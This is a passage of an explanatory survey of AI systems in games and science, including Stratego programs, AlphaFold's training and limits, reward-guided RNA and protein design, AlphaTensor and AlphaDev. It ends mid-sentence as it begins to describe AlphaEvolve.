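DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play but remained weaker than the best humans. It reached third place on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer said he had never seen another program come close to the level needed to beat an experienced player.

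In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, lost one and drew four. Visitors to the 2025 World Championship then played it 40 times and won twice. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while Sokota and colleagues put the computing cost of earlier industrial work on Stratego in the millions.

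Ataraxos also started without human games. The main difficulty in training it was that the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. A bluff works well only until the opponent expects it, so training can swing between bluffing too much and too little. Ataraxos limited these swings with *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. Training began with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both together, so that the policy improved quickly at first and stabilised later.

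Ataraxos also brought back search. A separate *belief network*, trained on self-play games in which the true arrangement was known, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several likely arrangements from this network, plays out the candidate moves in each, and estimates the outcomes. It then makes one more training-style update to its policy, for that decision only, and chooses its move from the updated policy.

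The match was a harder test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and received $100 for every win on top of his $1,000 fee. He still scored only 15%, counting draws as half a win. If the games were independent, two equal players would produce a result this one-sided in Ataraxos's favour less than once in 3,000 matches. The games were not fully independent, since Niemeijer was looking for weaknesses, but that should have helped him.

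Stratego is turn-based, so Ataraxos did not face the pace of StarCraft II. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time game in which players move armies across a partly hidden grid. The agent learned through policy-gradient self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing, in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. An evenly matched player would win at least 32 of 50 games only about 3% of the time. The agent needed neither OpenAI Five's intermediate rewards nor AlphaStar's human replays, but Generals.io has far fewer kinds of unit and action than Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

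## AlphaFold: protein structures learned from known answers

A game program can learn from millions of games because a computer can quickly work out who won each one. Checking a predicted protein structure is much slower, since determining the real structure in a laboratory can take months or years. But by 2021 biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and these served as the correct answers in AlphaFold's training.

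### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed, using the enzyme ribonuclease, that the amino acid sequence alone can determine the shape. Rothman (2023) explains in *Starting at Go* that this made folding a physics problem, in which the chain settles into the lowest-energy shape it can reach. But a chain can take an enormous number of shapes, many of which can trap it partway, so direct calculation was impractical for all but the simplest proteins.

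By around 2010 researchers had begun to use evidence from evolution. Suppose positions 20 and 75 of a protein touch, with a positive charge at one and a negative charge at the other. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the second. When two positions change together like this across many related proteins, they are probably close in the folded shape.

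The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a public archive where researchers deposit the protein structures they determine. *Before and after AlphaFold2* (Bertoline, Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports that it held about 201,000 entries in January 2023, less than one for every thousand of the roughly 230 million known protein sequences.

Every two years, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) tests prediction methods on structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet released. Teams therefore can't tune their methods to fit the answers.

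### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. AlphaFold 1 used a neural network, trained on PDB structures, to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids in the chain. A separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted these predictions as well as possible.

AlphaFold 1 produced the best structure for 25 of 43 test proteins, while the next best method did so for three. Its median error was 6.6 ångströms (Å), more than four times the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). According to Hassabis, quoted by Rothman, DeepMind concluded about six months after the competition that AlphaFold 1 could not be improved enough to be useful to biologists, and started again. He said that the new system did worse than the old one for the next six months to a year.

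### AlphaFold 2, step by step

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, which starts from a protein's amino acid sequence. Standard search tools find related sequences in large databases and line them up in a *multiple sequence alignment*, a table with a row for each related protein and a column for each position in the chain. If the PDB contains structures of similar proteins, the system can use a few of them as templates.

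A network called the *Evoformer* processes the alignment together with a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions. For a protein with 300 amino acids, this pair table has 90,000 entries. In each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks, information passes from the alignment to the pair table and back. A pattern of linked mutations can therefore change the estimated relation between two positions, which then affects how the network processes the rest of the alignment.

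The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. This makes consistent shapes easier to learn, though it does not strictly enforce the rule.

The *structure module* turns this information into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. The pieces don't have to stay connected during this process, so the module can correct one section of the chain without moving everything attached to it.

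The system then feeds its output back through the whole network, a step called *recycling*. Four passes through the 48 blocks give 192 intermediate stages, and Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape at each one. For the protein LmrP, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the shape several times and needed nearly all the stages.

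AlphaFold outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. A last physics-based step corrects unrealistic bonds but doesn't make the structure more accurate.

### An error for every atom

The main part of AlphaFold 2's loss is the *frame-aligned point error*. A frame is the position and orientation of one amino acid. The training procedure lines up the predicted and true frames of an amino acid, measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position, and repeats this for all the other frames. Apart from scaling constants, the loss is

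$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}}\,N_{\text{atoms}}}\sum_k\sum_i \min\left(d_{\max},\ \lVert x_i^{(k)}-\hat{x}_i^{(k)}\rVert\right)$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the predicted position of atom $i$ as measured from frame $k$, $\hat{x}_i^{(k)}$ is its true position measured from the true frame, and $d_{\max}$ is a cap on each error.

Suppose a protein has two equal halves, and the network predicts each half perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong. Suppose also that the error for each atom is capped at 10 Å. Measured from a frame in either half, the atoms in that half have zero error. If the atoms in the other half are all more than 10 Å out of place, each has a capped error of 10 Å, so the average is 5 Å. Without the cap, one badly placed section could dominate the loss.

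The frames also help the network tell a protein from its mirror image. Both have the same distances between atoms, but an atom on the left of an amino acid in one is on the right in the other.

DeepMind first trained the network on pieces of protein 256 amino acids long. Each amino acid has one frame and three backbone atoms, so a piece gives $256 \times 768$, or about 197,000, errors. These errors aren't independent, since they all come from the positions of 768 atoms, but they still provide more feedback than the single +1 or −1 from a game of Go.

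The errors also show which way to change the weights. Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and places an atom at position $2w$ on a line. If $w$ is 1 and the correct position is 5, the network places the atom at 2, and the error is 3. Calculus shows that raising $w$ will reduce the error. A learner that received only a score of −3 would have to try another value of $w$ to find out whether to raise or lower it.

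AlphaFold's published training is supervised learning. Comparing the predicted coordinates with the correct ones gives an error for every atom, and gradients carry those errors back to all the network's weights. AlphaFold 2 refines its prediction over many steps, but these steps are calculations inside the network, so their effect on the result can be calculated using calculus. The training procedure also applies the loss to intermediate structures. It doesn't need to trace a reward back through a sequence of actions.

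The other parts of the loss also use known answers. In one, the training procedure hides some of the amino acids in the alignment and the network predicts them.

### Learning from its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 could reach high accuracy with supervised learning on PDB data alone. They improved it with *self-distillation*. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, most of which had no known structure, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. They gave the new network only parts of the proteins and smaller alignments, so it couldn't easily reproduce the old network's predictions.

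This part of AlphaFold's training most resembles self-play, because the system generated some of its own training data. But every finished game of Go has a real winner, which can correct a program's mistaken evaluations. AlphaFold's only check on the new structures was the first network's estimate of its own accuracy. That estimate was useful because the network had learned it from real structures, but a confident mistake could still enter the new training set.

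The first stage of training took about a week on 128 TPU cores, and fine-tuning took another four days.

### CASP14 and the ablations

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. The backbone is the main chain, without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. The test covered 87 sections of protein, and the 95% confidence intervals for the backbone errors were far apart (0.85–1.16 Å and 2.7–4.0 Å), so AlphaFold's lead is very unlikely to be due to luck. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, which can hide some mistakes.

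Results were similar in a larger test of 3,144 recently released protein chains without a close match in the training data, where the median backbone error was 1.46 Å.

Jumper and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or changed parts of the system, and found that many parts contributed to its accuracy. For example, the Evoformer's triangle updates come in two forms. Either worked well alone, but the two worked better together.

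The related sequences were much more important. DeepMind tested AlphaFold without two databases of sequences, many from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Accuracy on a 100-point scale fell by 0.4 points without the first, 0.7 without the second and 6.1 without both. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. It generally fell sharply when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 made little further difference.

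Bertoline and colleagues cite a more extreme test, in which AlphaFold 2 received only the protein's own sequence. Its score for overall shape fell from 0.85 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 usually means the general fold is right. The drop may exaggerate how much any predictor needs an alignment, because AlphaFold 2 was trained with alignments. ESMFold, which learned patterns from a large collection of protein sequences and needs no alignment, scored 0.68.

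Another laboratory soon came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues built RoseTTAFold from the outline that DeepMind had presented at the CASP meeting, before the full method was public (*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, 2021). Only AlphaFold 2 was more accurate among the CASP14 methods they compared it with. They suggest that limited computer memory, which restricted the size of their networks, may explain some of the remaining gap.

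### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 relies less on the sequence alignment and replaces the structure module with a *diffusion* network. This network learns to recover the true atomic coordinates from copies with random noise added. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in repeated steps.

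This is still supervised learning. A prediction takes many steps, but the diffusion network trains on one step at a time, with the true coordinates as the answer to each. Training therefore doesn't require identifying which earlier step caused an error in the final structure.

The new design also introduced a new kind of error, sometimes predicting compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed structure. To reduce these errors, DeepMind added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data, because that version usually represented such regions as long, loose loops.

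AlphaFold 3 was much more accurate than standard docking programs at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, even though those programs received information from the solved structure. It also beat the automated systems in the comparison at predicting RNA structures, but not the best CASP15 entry, which had help from human experts.

The review article *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* notes that AlphaFold 3's structure module abandons almost everything that people had thought made AlphaFold 2 successful. This fits DeepMind's earlier finding that removing most of the old module's complexity only slightly reduced accuracy. Both versions depended on the known structures in the PDB, but the detailed geometry built into AlphaFold 2 was evidently only one way to learn from them.

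### Current use and known limits

AlphaFold's public database contains predictions for about 200 million proteins. More than three million researchers use it, according to Hassabis in the ten-year retrospective on AlphaGo, published in March 2026. This is the company's own figure. Biologists use the predictions to interpret unclear laboratory images and plan experiments. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 project, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

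AlphaFold 2's main limits concern proteins that move or change shape. Many proteins switch between shapes, often when another molecule binds to them, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one. In a test that Bertoline and colleagues describe, 67% of the predictions resembled the shape with the other molecule attached. Predictions were less accurate for proteins whose two shapes differed more. Some protein regions have no stable shape, and AlphaFold 2 usually assigns low confidence to its predictions for them.

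AlphaFold 2 is also poor at predicting the effects of mutations. Changing a single amino acid can stop a protein from folding properly, but AlphaFold's predictions for the normal and mutated versions typically differ by less than 1 Å. Its confidence scores also do not track how much a mutation destabilises the protein.

The training data helps explain these weaknesses. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold generally produces the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. A protein that fails to fold rarely produces a structure that anyone can deposit, so the PDB contains few examples. The training data also contains finished shapes but not the process of folding. Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them.

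Bertoline and colleagues also conclude that AlphaFold 2 cannot predict novel structures, because it relies on known structures and related sequences. This seems too strong, given the model's accuracy on recent proteins without close matches in its training data. The evidence supports the narrower claim that AlphaFold 2 performs poorly when it has few related sequences to compare.

### How AlphaFold is related to AlphaGo

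In his retrospective, Hassabis presents AlphaFold as AlphaGo's successor. He argues that AlphaGo, by handling the enormous number of possibilities in Go, showed that AI could help with the complexity of the physical world. He says protein folding was the first such problem DeepMind took on. He also says DeepMind applied AlphaGo's approach to "many other areas of science and mathematics", which implies that AlphaFold used that approach too.

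AlphaFold does have a historical connection to AlphaGo. According to Rothman, Hassabis said that the protein project began "roughly the day we came back from the AlphaGo match in Seoul". Hassabis is an author of the AlphaFold 2 paper, as are David Silver, lead author of the first AlphaGo paper, and Oriol Vinyals, lead author of the AlphaStar paper. AlphaGo's success probably also made it easier to commit to an ambitious scientific project.

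The technical connection is much weaker. Both systems use deep neural networks on problems with too many possibilities to check one by one, but AlphaFold 2 has no opponent, reward or tree search. It most resembles AlphaGo's network trained to imitate human moves, which AlphaGo Zero later did without. The retrospective itself calls AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

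DeepMind also had little reason to use reward here. Calculating a reward would have meant comparing the predicted structure with the known one and reducing thousands of useful errors to one number. Where no structure was known, nobody had a quick and reliable way to score the prediction.

### Designing RNA by reward

Reward is more useful for the reverse problem of design, in which researchers choose a shape or function and look for a sequence that produces it. Many sequences may work, and often nobody knows a correct answer in advance, but a computer program or an experiment can score a candidate.

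*Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning* (Eastman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases. The target specified which bases should pair up. The agent started with a random sequence and changed one base at a time, or sometimes a pair. It received a fixed reward when a standard program predicted that the sequence would fold into the target, and zero for every other action.

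The training targets came from folding random sequences of 32 bases, so the researchers already had at least one solution to each. They did not show these solutions to the agent and accepted any sequence that folded into the target. Because the reward was sparse, they began with targets that several of the random sequences had produced, which were easier to solve by chance, and added harder ones later.

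The agent solved 60 of 100 puzzles made by players of the online game Eterna, compared with 54 for the best earlier program. It solved 71% of the puzzles with fewer than 150 bases but only 38% of the longer ones. It solved 56 of the 60 within three hours, and most of those within a minute, so more time rarely helped. The researchers checked the answers only by computer, so the result does not show how many of the sequences would fold correctly in a laboratory.

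### Building protein shells by tree search

In *Top-down design of protein architectures with reinforcement learning*, Lutz, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Monte Carlo tree search to design proteins and tested the results in the laboratory. One goal was to design a tiny hollow shell made from 60 copies of the same protein. The search built the protein from short pieces, alternating between straight helices of 14 possible lengths and connecting loops of 316 types. A protein of 100 amino acids needs about nine pieces, which gives around $10^{17}$ combinations.

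The search chose each piece at random, according to weights stored in the tree. After each addition, it checked whether the growing protein collided with itself or with the other 59 copies. If there was no collision, the search raised the weights of that piece and of the earlier choices that led to it. It scored the completed shape for properties such as how tightly the shell packed, then used the score to adjust the weights of all the choices along the path.

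The Institute for Protein Design's announcement, *Top-down design of protein architectures with reinforcement learning* (2023), compares the method to those used in chess and Go. The tree search and the use of a final score justify the comparison, but the method has no policy or value network. Its weights belong to particular branches of a tree, so what it learns in one tree does not help it in another. In this respect it is closer to Michie's matchboxes than to AlphaGo.

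Other programs then designed amino acid sequences for 220,000 of the shapes. The team filtered these, partly with AlphaFold, and made 368 of them in bacteria. Of these, 208 produced soluble protein and two formed uniform shells of the intended size, a success rate of about 0.5%. Both shells matched their designs very closely. In the better one, a single protein differed from the design by 0.59 Å and the whole shell by 1.39 Å.

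The shells also worked as carriers for other proteins. One shell carrying an influenza protein produced a slightly stronger antibody response in mice than a vaccine candidate already in clinical trials, and the difference was statistically significant.

Either the tree search or the later steps could have caused the low success rate. When the team used a newer program to write six sequences for one of the working shells, two of the sequences formed the shell. That suggests the choice of sequence matters, but the researchers already knew that this shape could work. A later project, *Bond-centric modular design of protein assemblies*, used generative networks and simple geometric rules to build more than 20 protein cages and lattices, with success rates of 10% to 50%. Its structures were of a different kind, so comparing the success rates doesn't show which method is better.

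### Training protein language models by reward

A protein language model generates a protein one amino acid at a time, as a text model generates words. It learns from natural sequences, so its proteins tend to have properties typical of natural ones. *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models* (Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtRL, which treats the model as a policy and trains it to produce proteins that score well on a chosen measure. Like AlphaStar's training, ProtRL penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference model that learned by imitation.

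The researchers compared ProtRL, which trains the model by reward, with a simpler method that repeatedly trained the model to imitate the best tenth of its own proteins. The aim was to make a rare type of enzyme, and at first a classifier labelled about 10% of the model's proteins as that type. ProtRL raised this to about 60% in two rounds, while the imitation method never got above about 30%. This is good evidence that training by reward raised the classifier's score more effectively, but weaker evidence that it produced better enzymes. The same classifier provided both the reward and the final measurement, and the predicted structures at first became less plausible.

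The laboratory results are more convincing. Stocco and colleagues designed new versions of a natural protein that binds to EGFR, a receptor involved in several cancers. They measured the *dissociation constant*, which is lower when the binding is tighter, and found it was 47.4 nanomolar (nM) for the natural protein.

| Round | Training | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
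| First | Imitation of related natural proteins | 6 | 3 | 44.4 nM |
| Second | Preferences from first-round and public data | 21 | 9 | 12.3 nM |
| Final | Reward from the team's own measurements | 22 | 16 | 5.5 nM |

The campaign tested only 89 designs. The best one bound about nine times more tightly than the natural protein, and more tightly than the best earlier variant, which researchers had found by screening a library of about 12 million.

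The rise in the share of designs that bound, from 50% to 73%, is less certain. If the true rate had been 73% all along, a test of six designs would have produced three or fewer binders about 20% of the time. The team also chose the final 22 designs with new filters based on its earlier measurements, and it did not test the filters without the reward training. The experiment therefore shows that the complete process worked, but not how much the filters and the reward training each contributed.

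The other 40 designs came from two attempts between the second and final rounds, in which the team changed the training settings. Far fewer designs bound in one attempt, and the model probably drifted too far from the natural protein in the other. Stocco and colleagues also found that public measurements often disagreed with their own. They concluded that these conflicting rewards could have harmed training, and used only their own data in the final round.

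Each experiment scores a whole protein, so the model still has to work out which amino acids deserve the credit. ProtRL offers an estimate for each one by comparing the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the sequence so far, $a$ is the next amino acid, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the probability of an amino acid from 10% to 40%, the amino acid's credit is $0.1\ln 4$, or about 0.14. In one enzyme, replacing an amino acid essential to the chemical reaction caused a sharp local drop in this credit. But for the EGFR designs, the credit did not correlate significantly with how tightly a protein bound. The credit shows which amino acids training made more probable, and these may differ from the ones that make the protein work.

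### Reward and gradients in 2026

Reward can also guide the search for a design without changing the network. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) uses beam search, which develops several candidates at once and keeps the most promising. One reward is a structure predictor's estimate of its error where the designed protein meets its target protein, and another is the number of hydrogen bonds between the two. On most targets, beam search worked better with either or both rewards than with neither.

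Protein designers therefore often use predictors like AlphaFold to check their designs. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) counts a designed binder as successful if its predicted structure passes three tests, two based on the predictor's confidence and one on how closely the structure matches the intended shape. These checks are fast enough to score thousands of designs, but a design can pass because the prediction is wrong, so laboratory tests are still necessary.

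AlphaFold can also guide design without training by reward. *TorchCraft* (2026) starts with adjustable probabilities for the amino acid at each position and passes them through AlphaFold 3, whose weights stay fixed. It then uses gradients from the predicted structure to adjust the probabilities and improve the design. The method has produced binders that worked in laboratory tests, including small antibody fragments. Because AlphaFold 3 is differentiable, TorchCraft can directly compute how each position affects the predicted result, whereas ProtRL has to infer this from the scores of many complete proteins.

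## Matrix multiplication, sorting and plasma control

Scientific problems don't usually come with legal moves and a final result, as chess and Go do, so researchers must define the state, the available actions, the end of an episode and the score before they can train a system by reward. The score must be quick to calculate because training may take millions of attempts. DeepMind turned matrix multiplication, sorting and the control of a fusion device into games in this way.

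| System | State | Action | End of the episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | The part of the calculation still missing | Add one multiplication | Nothing is missing, or the moves run out | −1 per multiplication, and a penalty for anything still missing |
| AlphaDev (2023) | The program so far and its effect on test inputs | Add one instruction | The instructions run out | Correct output and speed |
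| Tokamak controller (2022) | The plasma, observed through sensors | Set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils | The experiment finishes or breaks a limit | Closeness to the targets, and a penalty for breaking a limit |

A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve (2025), also relies on automatic scores, but it uses them to select programs and not to train a policy.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The product of two 2×2 matrices is

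$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2\\ a_3 & a_4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_1 & b_2\\ b_3 & b_4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} a_1b_1+a_2b_3 & a_1b_2+a_2b_4\\ a_3b_1+a_4b_3 & a_3b_2+a_4b_4\end{pmatrix}$$

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned} m_1&=(a_1+a_4)(b_1+b_4) & m_2&=(a_3+a_4)\,b_1\\ m_3&=a_1(b_2-b_4) & m_4&=a_4(b_3-b_1)\\ m_5&=(a_1+a_2)\,b_4 & m_6&=(a_3-a_1)(b_1+b_2)\\ m_7&=(a_2-a_4)(b_3+b_4) \end{aligned}$$

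Adding and subtracting these seven products gives all four entries of the answer. For example, the top right entry is $m_3+m_5$, which expands to $a_1b_2-a_1b_4+a_1b_4+a_2b_4$, and the two middle terms cancel.

The method needs more additions, so it doesn't help when multiplying a few small numbers. But each $a$ and $b$ can stand for a block of a larger matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes $7\times7=49$ multiplications instead of 64. The savings grow with each further level.

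Finding such methods is equivalent to splitting up a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The tensor for 2×2 matrices has 4×4×4 entries. Each entry is 1 if the product of a particular $a$ and $b$ belongs in a particular position of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Eight entries are 1, one for each product in the ordinary method.

Three lists of numbers describe a single multiplication: $u$ gives the combination of $a$'s, $v$ the combination of $b$'s, and $w$ the positions in the answer that use the result. Strassen's $m_3$ multiplies $a_1$ by $b_2-b_4$ and contributes to the second and fourth positions, so

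$$u=(1,0,0,0),\qquad v=(0,1,0,-1),\qquad w=(0,1,0,1)$$

Multiplying every entry of $u$ by every entry of $v$ and every entry of $w$ produces a tensor called a *rank-one* term. If several of these terms add up to the multiplication tensor, the corresponding multiplications give the right answer for any two matrices. Strassen's method therefore splits the tensor into seven rank-one terms, and finding a method with fewer multiplications means finding a split with fewer terms. The smallest number of terms that works is the *rank* of the tensor. Nobody knows the rank even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method takes 23 multiplications.

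### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this search into a single-player game. The starting position is the multiplication tensor. On each move the player chooses $u$, $v$ and $w$, usually with entries from −2 to 2, and subtracts the resulting rank-one term. The game ends when every entry of the tensor is zero or the player reaches the move limit. If every entry is zero, the moves give a correct algorithm, because the subtracted terms add up to the original tensor.

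Each move has a reward of −1, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the ordinary method scores −8. A player who runs out of moves gets a further penalty, based on an upper bound on the number of terms needed to remove what is left. If a game allows 10 moves and the remaining tensor needs at most five more terms, the total is −15. Without this penalty, every unfinished game would score −10, however close the player had come to a solution.

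A useless move also gets a reward of −1, so the immediate reward doesn't distinguish it from a good one. But a good move leaves fewer moves needed to finish the game. After three of Strassen's seven moves, the best continuation has a value of −4, while after three wasted moves it would still be −7. AlphaTensor's network learned to estimate these values, and the estimates guided a tree search based on AlphaZero's.

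The number of possible moves is enormous. For 4×4 matrices, each of the three lists has 16 entries, so even if every entry is 0 or 1 there are $2^{48}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, possible moves, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go. The network therefore proposed a sample of moves for the search to consider. The search was also changed to favour moves that might lead to an exceptionally good result over moves with the best average result, because one excellent game is enough to establish a new algorithm, whereas a player in a match needs to win reliably.

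AlphaTensor learned from solved examples as well as from reward. Splitting a tensor into terms is hard, so Fawzi and colleagues worked backwards, adding up random terms to make five million tensors with known solutions. The network learned to reproduce these solutions while also learning from its own games. The combination worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though the random tensors had different properties from the real targets. The examples included no human multiplication algorithms.

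Because the same multiplication has many equivalent tensors, the researchers also rewrote each target in about 100,000 forms and let AlphaTensor play from all of them. A solution to any one form converts into a solution to the original problem, so AlphaTensor needed to solve only one form well.

### What AlphaTensor found, and what mathematicians added

AlphaTensor's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and $1+1=0$. Applied repeatedly to blocks, as Strassen's is, the algorithm multiplies two $N\times N$ matrices in about $N^{2.778}$ operations, compared with $N^{2.807}$ for Strassen's. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, which need six levels of 4×4 blocks, it uses 22% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

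The algorithm doesn't work for ordinary numbers. Modulo 2, adding a term to itself gives zero, so terms can cancel that would remain in ordinary arithmetic. For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 new algorithms, but none with fewer than 49 multiplications. It did reduce the number of multiplications for some other sizes, for example from 80 to 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one.

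AlphaTensor also helped researchers find a general method for multiplying a *skew-symmetric* matrix by a list of numbers. Such a matrix changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The researchers noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for small matrices, extended it to matrices of any size $n$, and proved that it works. Their method needs $(n-1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications, so 54 for $n=10$, while the earlier method needed roughly $n^2$.

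Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, since moving data and adding numbers also take time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore trained a version with an extra reward for short running times on a particular processor. On a graphics processor and a TPU, it found algorithms that ran faster than two levels of Strassen's method. The new algorithms used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the compiler could combine their operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one processor did less well on the other.

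AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$ is still not the end of the story* (2022; the letters are the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors). They started with AlphaTensor's algorithm and repeatedly transformed it into others that give the same answer, until they could remove a multiplication.

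The same technique produced a different 47-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices, this time starting from the ordinary method, which uses 64. Kauers and Moosbauer matched AlphaTensor's best-known result without training on reward or starting from AlphaTensor's solution. However, they already knew that 47 was possible, which AlphaTensor's designers had not known.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) presents AlphaTensor as evidence that deep reinforcement learning can solve hard problems of this type and produce new, provably correct knowledge. The results support that claim, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is the best method. AlphaTensor also took a lot of computation. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023), which proposes an alternative based on constraint programming, points to its complicated design and its week of training on 64 TPUs, a figure that excludes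 the 1,600 separate TPU-based processes that played the games. *OpenTensor* (2024), an independent reproduction, also found efficient algorithms, so the general approach works outside DeepMind.

### AlphaDev: sorting one instruction at a time

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied a similar approach to short computer programs. Their system, AlphaDev, wrote in *assembly*, a language of elementary processor instructions, such as copying a number or comparing two. Programmers normally write in a higher-level language and use a compiler to translate their code into these instructions, but the translation can leave small inefficiencies.

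In AlphaDev's game, a move adds one instruction to the program. The system then runs the unfinished program on test inputs, and the state includes the program and the contents of the processor's memory after the run. Part of the reward depends on how much of the output is correct. The rest is a penalty for slowness, which the researchers measured by either counting the program's instructions or timing it. AlphaDev used AlphaZero-style search and estimated the value of each part of the reward separately.

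Rewarding partly correct output makes rewards more frequent early in training, when the system would rarely find a perfect program. Finished programs for short lists are easy to check. Three numbers can be arranged in only 13 ways, including ties, so a program that only compares and copies numbers is correct if it sorts all 13. Five numbers can be arranged in 541 ways.

AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the human benchmark. For four numbers it matched the benchmark's 28, and for five it used 42 instead of 46. The saving for three numbers can be checked by hand. The benchmark program finds the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The smaller of A and B is therefore the smallest of all three, so AlphaDev's program can leave out one instruction.

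DeepMind's engineers translated the new routines into C++ and added them to LLVM's widely used standard C++ library. Mankowitz and colleagues report speed improvements of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is smaller for long lists because the library sorts them mainly by dividing them into smaller parts, and the new routines only speed up sorting the very short parts at the end.

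Much of this may not have been new. AlphaDev's fixed-length programs follow *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of comparisons that computer scientists had studied for decades. AlphaDev improved how processors carry them out. The 70% figure is also relative to the old library code, which used conditional jumps. A processor predicts which way each jump will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. A good part of the gain therefore probably came from removing these jumps, which programmers already knew how to do, rather than from the one or more instructions that AlphaDev saved.

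The comparison with ordinary search gives better evidence that the training was useful. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs to find its results, while a random search that gradually modified programs examined up to 31 trillion. This doesn't show that reward was necessary, because a search designed for sorting might do much better than the one they tested.

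### AlphaEvolve: selecting programs by score

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a purpose-built game and network. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) instead uses large language models that can already write code. The user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, code that runs any proposed program and returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

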